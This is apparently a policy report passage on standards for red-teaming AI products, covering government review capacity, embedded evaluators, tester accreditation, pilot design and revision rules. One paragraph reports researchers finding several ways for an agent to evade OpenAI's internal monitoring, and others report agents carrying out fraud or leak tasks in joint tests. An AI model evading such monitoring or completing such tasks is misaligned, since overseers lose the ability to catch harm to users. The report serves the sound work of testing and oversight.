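A bank-style test of nine to 12 months would need a much larger organisation than the 30-day review in Executive Order 14409, because more tests would be under way at once if submissions arrived at the same rate. In 2006, the Common Criteria had 142 products in evaluation and five to seven more arriving each month. By the same arithmetic, each evaluation would have taken about two years if those numbers had been steady.

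Averages also don't show busy periods. If developers released models at random times, a team with room for two 30-day reviews would have three or more to do about 39% of the time. With room for four, it would be overloaded about 8% of the time. In practice, competitors often release models within days of one another, so a government team would need even more spare capacity.

These figures cover only frontier models. Many more products, such as the booking assistant, are built on those models. Outside firms and accredited laboratories are the realistic choices for testing these products, with officials checking a sample of their work.

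### The NSA as setter and verifier

Under the executive order, the NSA both helps to set the threshold for frontier models and decides which models exceed it. Mingyan (Iris) Liu criticised this double role in an October 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, arguing that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. If the NSA wrongly includes a model, the developer loses time and money for no gain in security. If it wrongly leaves one out, the developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

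The NSA does not set the threshold alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the Treasury as leading the work on securing frontier models, together with the defence and homeland security departments. But the NSA has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Developers also have some reason to want a second opinion because the NSA promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator widely suspected of containing an NSA backdoor.

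Liu proposes that the Defense Department have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, test the models. Developers would give a centre access, and it would run the classified tests in a secure setting and keep full logs. For each threshold, it would report whether the model exceeded it, fell short of it or had inconclusive results. The NSA's director would still make the decision, but the centre's evidence would be on record.

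The full memo, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, with a smaller pilot if the money isn't available. At 27 models a year, the running costs would be about $740,000 to $1.9 million per model. That is a lot for a test of cyber capabilities alone, but small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The annual running costs would also be at least twice the entire budget of NIST's testing centre.

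The research centres would be independent of developers because they can't depend on them for funding. They would be less independent of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay them. Liu compares the plan to FedRAMP, where outside assessors examine cloud services and officials make the final decision. But cloud companies pay those assessors, so her plan has the better funding arrangement.

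Her plan would probably catch technical errors, but it would not help a developer that disagreed with the threshold. To help such a developer, the government would need to provide a written summary of the findings and a right of appeal to someone outside the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department. NIST belongs to the same department, so the centre could provide a second opinion from outside the defence agencies.

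### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two developers tried another way of giving outsiders access. One of them, Anthropic, announced on 15 October that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

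In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

An earlier exercise suggests what such access can achieve. Over three weeks, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. Testers who saw only the released product could hardly have discovered this gap. OpenAI now monitors reinforcement learning runs for its most capable models.

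The comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence. Bank examiners are public officials with legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its evaluators, so they may hesitate to publish something that could end their access. Like bank examiners, they may also grow friendly with the staff they see every day.

A standard could address some of this by setting minimum publication rights. Reports should mark and explain every redaction, and developers should not be able to delay publication beyond a fixed limit, such as 90 days. If a developer ends an agreement early, both sides should have to say so publicly.

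### Accrediting AI testers

Few developers will have evaluators based in their offices, so most buyers will depend on testing firms they know little about. Accreditation could help them choose. NIST already accredits laboratories for Common Criteria and FIPS 140 testing. According to GAO, NIST visits each laboratory, requires it to take a proficiency test and reviews it every year. But accreditation means only that a laboratory is competent and follows the relevant standards, and does not guarantee any particular result.

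There are similar proposals for AI. After workshops in 2022 on the history of standards in other industries, CSET recommended a study on choosing accreditation bodies, so that different certifiers would apply AI standards consistently. The VET AI Act, a Senate bill first introduced in 2024, would have NIST write guidelines for outside evaluators and have a committee advise on certifying them. In 2025 the British government decided to start with a professional certification or registration scheme for the people who check AI systems.

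Organisations can already get an accredited certificate for how they manage AI. It is based on the standard ISO/IEC 42001, and a 2025 companion standard sets rules for the bodies that issue it. A company can earn the certificate for sound policies and records without anyone attacking its model. If hospitals began to accept it as proof of security, they would repeat the mistake of paying for paperwork.

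For red teamers, the proficiency test should be the main part of accreditation. A practice system with planted flaws would suit this well, as long as some of the flaws can't be found with published attacks. The accreditor would need to build new systems and repeat the test every few months, because firms would learn the old flaws and attacks would change. Small firms could then qualify without an expensive audit of their management.

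Accreditation alone would not stop vendors from looking for a lenient tester, but there is good evidence that changing who pays would help. In a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had some pollution auditors work under the usual system, in which the factory chose and paid them. They randomly assigned other auditors to factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had inspectors repeat a sample of their measurements. The second group was about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

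The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment rule alone contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than an attack on a language model. But the arrangement would be simple to copy. The booking assistant's vendor would pay its fee to the scheme, the scheme would randomly pick an accredited firm with the right skills, and a second firm would repeat a sample of the attacks.

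## Piloting and revising the standard

Several numbers in the draft requirements for the booking assistant, including the 120 hours of outside testing, are informed guesses. A standards body can check them in a pilot before anyone has to follow them. It will need to keep checking them after publication, because models and attacks change faster than committees usually revise standards.

### Several teams and one product

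For a pilot, the body would have several outside teams use the draft to test the same version of a product without talking to one another. Four teams working 120 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $48,000. Each team would record how long each clause took to follow and when they found each flaw. If the teams were still finding serious flaws in the last few hours, 120 hours would be too few. If they found nothing serious after hour 60, small vendors could probably pay for fewer hours.

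Two assessors should then separately check every team's report against the draft. If they disagree about whether a team complied, the committee needs to rewrite the clause, even if the testing was good. The body should also decide in advance which results would lead it to change the text, because people who have spent a year on a draft can usually find reasons to keep it.

The wording of the draft may affect what testers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took five real sets of instructions for human red teamers and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they named it at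 the middle level of detail. Instructions with examples led to more successes, and those with explicit definitions of harm led to fewer.

The result on definitions is awkward for a committee, which needs definitions so that different teams count the same things. It is also less certain than the result on detail, because the definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, which differed in other ways. People may also respond differently from the AI attacker. In a pilot, half the teams could see the definitions before they start and the other half only when they classify their results. Four teams are too few to reveal a small difference, so the body could first compare wordings with automated attackers and then try the best ones on people.

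Feffer and colleagues also recommend that red teams disclose their instructions. The reporting template for the booking assistant should have a field for them.

### Estimating what every team missed

A pilot can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many animals in a second catch are marked. Software engineers have used the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of defects in a program or document.

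Suppose two teams test the booking assistant in a pilot. The first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same as the first team's. The second team therefore found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws in the product, its 15 are half the total, so there are 30. The teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about five would remain undiscovered. In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws with *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

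The formula works only under these conditions:

- The product stays the same while both teams test it.
- Each team is equally likely to find any of the flaws, and one team's finding a flaw doesn't make the other more or less likely to find it.
- Reviewers can tell when two teams have found the same flaw.

A vendor can meet the first condition by freezing the version under test. The other conditions are doubtful for AI. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, and perhaps any competent team would have found the ten that both teams reported. In that case, the first team found ten harder flaws and the second found five, with none in common, so the pilot would give no upper limit on how many harder flaws remain.

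Teams that are kept apart can still make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that human teams working independently make correlated mistakes, and Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which this happens because some inputs are hard for everyone. Red teamers who have all read the same published jailbreaks are likely to have similar blind spots.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team specialises in prompts and the other in ordinary software, they will share few findings even if few flaws remain to be found. Reviewers also have to judge whether two findings are the same flaw, since two differently worded jailbreaks may exploit the same weakness or different ones. If they decided that the teams had only five flaws in common, the estimate would double to 60.

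*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of capture-recapture on requirements documents that NASA software professionals had inspected and whose defects were already known. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were usually too low. With four or five, the median error of the best versions was between 5% and 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also reports that the method underestimates the remaining faults. A language model is harder to inspect than a 16- or 17-page document, so a pilot should use at least four teams, and the body should treat the estimate as a probable minimum.

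Briand and colleagues also describe an older technique in which engineers planted defects and counted how many testers found. Its critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. The same may be true of the planted flaws proposed earlier for comparing and accrediting red teams. A team that finds 90% of the planted flaws may find a much smaller share of the real ones. It would be more realistic to put back flaws that earlier testers found in real products and developers have since fixed.

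### Joint tests by government institutes

Three joint tests by government AI institutes show what can go wrong when several organisations test the same model. The institutes belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which Britain coordinates, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The tests mostly used fixed sets of questions or tasks, which should be easier to reproduce than a red team's improvised attacks.

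In the first joint testing exercise, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff ran the same benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the Americans measured 96.4% accuracy on school mathematics problems and the Singaporeans 89.9%. After comparing code and logs, the teams traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how their programs extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

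On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100, and there was no such error to correct. The Americans, who had the highest score, had spent more time refining their prompts and had asked the model to reason step by step. Both approaches were legitimate, so a standard has to say how much effort testers should put into getting a model's best, or worst, results.

In the second test, staff from nine institutes questioned two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that graders sometimes judged the same answer differently when they saw it again. The institutes also had to add a "not applicable" category for answers that fitted neither of the two original categories. Even graders working in the same language disagreed, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving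 Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* stresses the importance of setting the criteria beforehand. A short rehearsal would reveal many such problems before the body paid for a full pilot.

The third test covered AI agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that on tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, one agent passed about 46% of the time and the other about 23%. These rates partly measure competence, because an agent failed some harmless tasks if it couldn't use its tools. Language models that graded the agents disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language.

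In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the institutes found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong file name, which ruined four of ten attempts. A red team that makes this kind of mistake may think a product has resisted an attack that never ran properly. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 automated attacks, recommends recording service failures separately from failures by the attacking model and doing at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target.

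Seah and colleagues also looked for the point at which more testing stopped helping. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process in an attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. The uncertainty in success rates fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off. The limits will differ for newer models and for human red teams, but a pilot could find them the same way.

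After a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the network's members planned further guidance on common evaluation problems, particularly in testing agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). These institutes would be well placed to pilot a red-teaming standard because they have already learned to share tools and compare logs.

### Standards and the pace of new models

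ISO/IEC registered its red-teaming specification, 42119-7, in April 2025 and had not finished it by December 2026. Developers would have released about 44 frontier models in that time at the rate the Atlantic Council gives, which is 18 in eight months.

A testing method doesn't have to change with every model, because a red team will still need to choose a harm, attack the product and keep a log. Specific attacks, attempt budgets and advice on automated grading go out of date much sooner.

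NIST is trying to shorten the standards process with "zero drafts", detailed proposals that it writes with public input and then gives to a standards organisation. It asks which topics to cover, publishes an outline, and then revises a full draft after comments. Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that the aim is for the document to enter the formal process "at an advanced stage". People who cannot attend years of committee meetings can also contribute by emailing NIST.

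The pilot project has been slow so far. NIST announced it in March 2025 and took 16 months to publish its first full draft, on documentation for AI models and datasets. The consultation on an outline for testing and evaluation closed in September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation*, but NIST still had only the outline at the end of July 2026. The full testing draft will provide a general framework and won't focus on specific methods, so it won't settle how to red-team a model. A standards committee can also rewrite whatever NIST sends, so zero drafts will save time only if the committee accepts most of the text, as ETSI did with the British code on AI security.

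NIST is inviting suggestions for further topics. It tries to avoid overlap with existing projects, and a general red-teaming draft might duplicate ISO/IEC 42119-7. A profile for one serious risk, such as agents leaking private records, would be a better choice.

### From Singapore's testing kit to ISO/IEC 42119-8

Singapore built and used AI testing tools before it proposed a standard. It launched AI Verify, a testing toolkit, in 2022 and later added Moonshot, a free program for testing language models. In April 2026 it hosted the ISO/IEC committee on AI and promoted its proposed standard, 42119-8, for testing systems that take in and produce text. According to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the proposal builds on AI Verify, a "starter kit" for testing applications based on language models, and the Global AI Assurance Sandbox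 scheme.

Singapore's institute also used Moonshot to run tests for the international network, so staff from other countries had worked with its methods before their national bodies discussed the proposal. The proposal cites the first two joint tests and names the British tool Inspect alongside Moonshot, which makes it look less like an attempt to standardise one country's product.

This route took about four years, but companies could use the toolkits in the meantime. Singapore can also update its software without waiting for an international vote.

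The ISO/IEC proposal deliberately leaves out numbers, such as a minimum count of prompts, so the text will go out of date more slowly but give assessors less to check. Governments could supply the numbers in national guidance, though vendors might then have to meet a different minimum in each country. An international annex that the committee could change quickly would avoid these differences.

### Rules for changing the text

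If the standard had a stable core and changeable annexes, the core would specify who must test, how independent the testers must be and what records they must keep. The annexes would specify the testing hours, the attempt budgets and the kinds of attack to try. Reports based on different editions of the annexes may not be comparable, so each report would have to name the edition it used. A small group could also change the standard substantially through an annex that few people read. The committee should publish every change with its reasons and allow at least a few weeks for objections.

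Fixed review dates prevent a committee from forgetting an old rule. Under ISO's procedures, a technical specification, such as the forthcoming 42119-7, is due for review within three years of publication. That may be acceptable for the core, but six-monthly reviews would suit the annexes better. Frequent reviews favour large companies, so the body should pay for some small vendors and independent testers to take part.

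An expiry clause is stricter, because a requirement lapses unless the committee votes to keep it. If NIST's password rules had come with such a clause, NIST would have had to defend them several times in 13 years. But a useful rule can lapse because people are busy or can't agree, as happened to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2025. The committee could reduce this risk by turning expired requirements into recommendations, so that vendors still had some guidance. Duties to keep logs and report results shouldn't expire, since the committee needs that information to revise the other requirements.

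Even six months is too long to wait when existing tests miss a new attack. The US National Fire Protection Association handles urgent problems through "tentative interim amendments" to its codes. Committee members vote separately on whether a change is technically right and whether it is an emergency, and the amendment then becomes a proposal for the next edition. A red-teaming body could do the same and have each emergency amendment expire after six months unless the full committee adopted it. Quick decisions get less scrutiny, so the body should use them to add a test or suspend a bad one, and use the normal process to change who must comply.

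### Signs that a standard has gone stale

A standard can go out of date between reviews. The table lists three warning signs, each of which can also have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Data to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Every product passes | Products have improved | All registered tests, including failed and abandoned ones, and results for a reference product with known flaws |
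| Incidents fall outside the standard's categories | A new kind of product has just come into use | The type of each incident, including "other", and the tests the product had passed |
| Testers do their most useful work outside the required tests | Good testers always explore | Hours spent and serious flaws found, for required and additional work separately |

NAAIMES calls a benchmark "saturated" when it no longer usefully distinguishes between high-scoring models. A red-teaming requirement can become saturated too, but a high pass rate alone doesn't prove it. To check for this, the body could keep a deliberately flawed booking assistant, add newly discovered weaknesses to it, and occasionally send it to testing firms without telling them what it was. If the flawed assistant passed, either the standard or the firms would need review. Sending it to several firms would help show which.

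After an incident, the body needs to know what the standard's tests covered. If an agent leaks records through a shared calendar and no required test includes calendars, the committee should consider adding one that does. If testers tried that route and missed the flaw, a new category wouldn't help, and the committee should look at their methods or the time they had.

Time sheets can show the third sign. Suppose testers spend 100 of their 120 hours on required attacks and find three serious flaws, then find nine more in the remaining 20 hours. They would have found serious flaws 15 times as fast when they ignored the list of required attacks. One such test could be luck or the work of an exceptional tester, but the same pattern across dozens of products would be a good reason to shorten the list.

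ISO/IEC has no general right to see the test reports of companies that use its standards. The organisation that accredits testers could instead require test data from any vendor that wants to claim compliance. It would mostly need counts, dates and categories, which vendors can share more safely than working attacks. It should publish the totals every year, so that outsiders can ask for a review even if the committee is satisfied with the current text.
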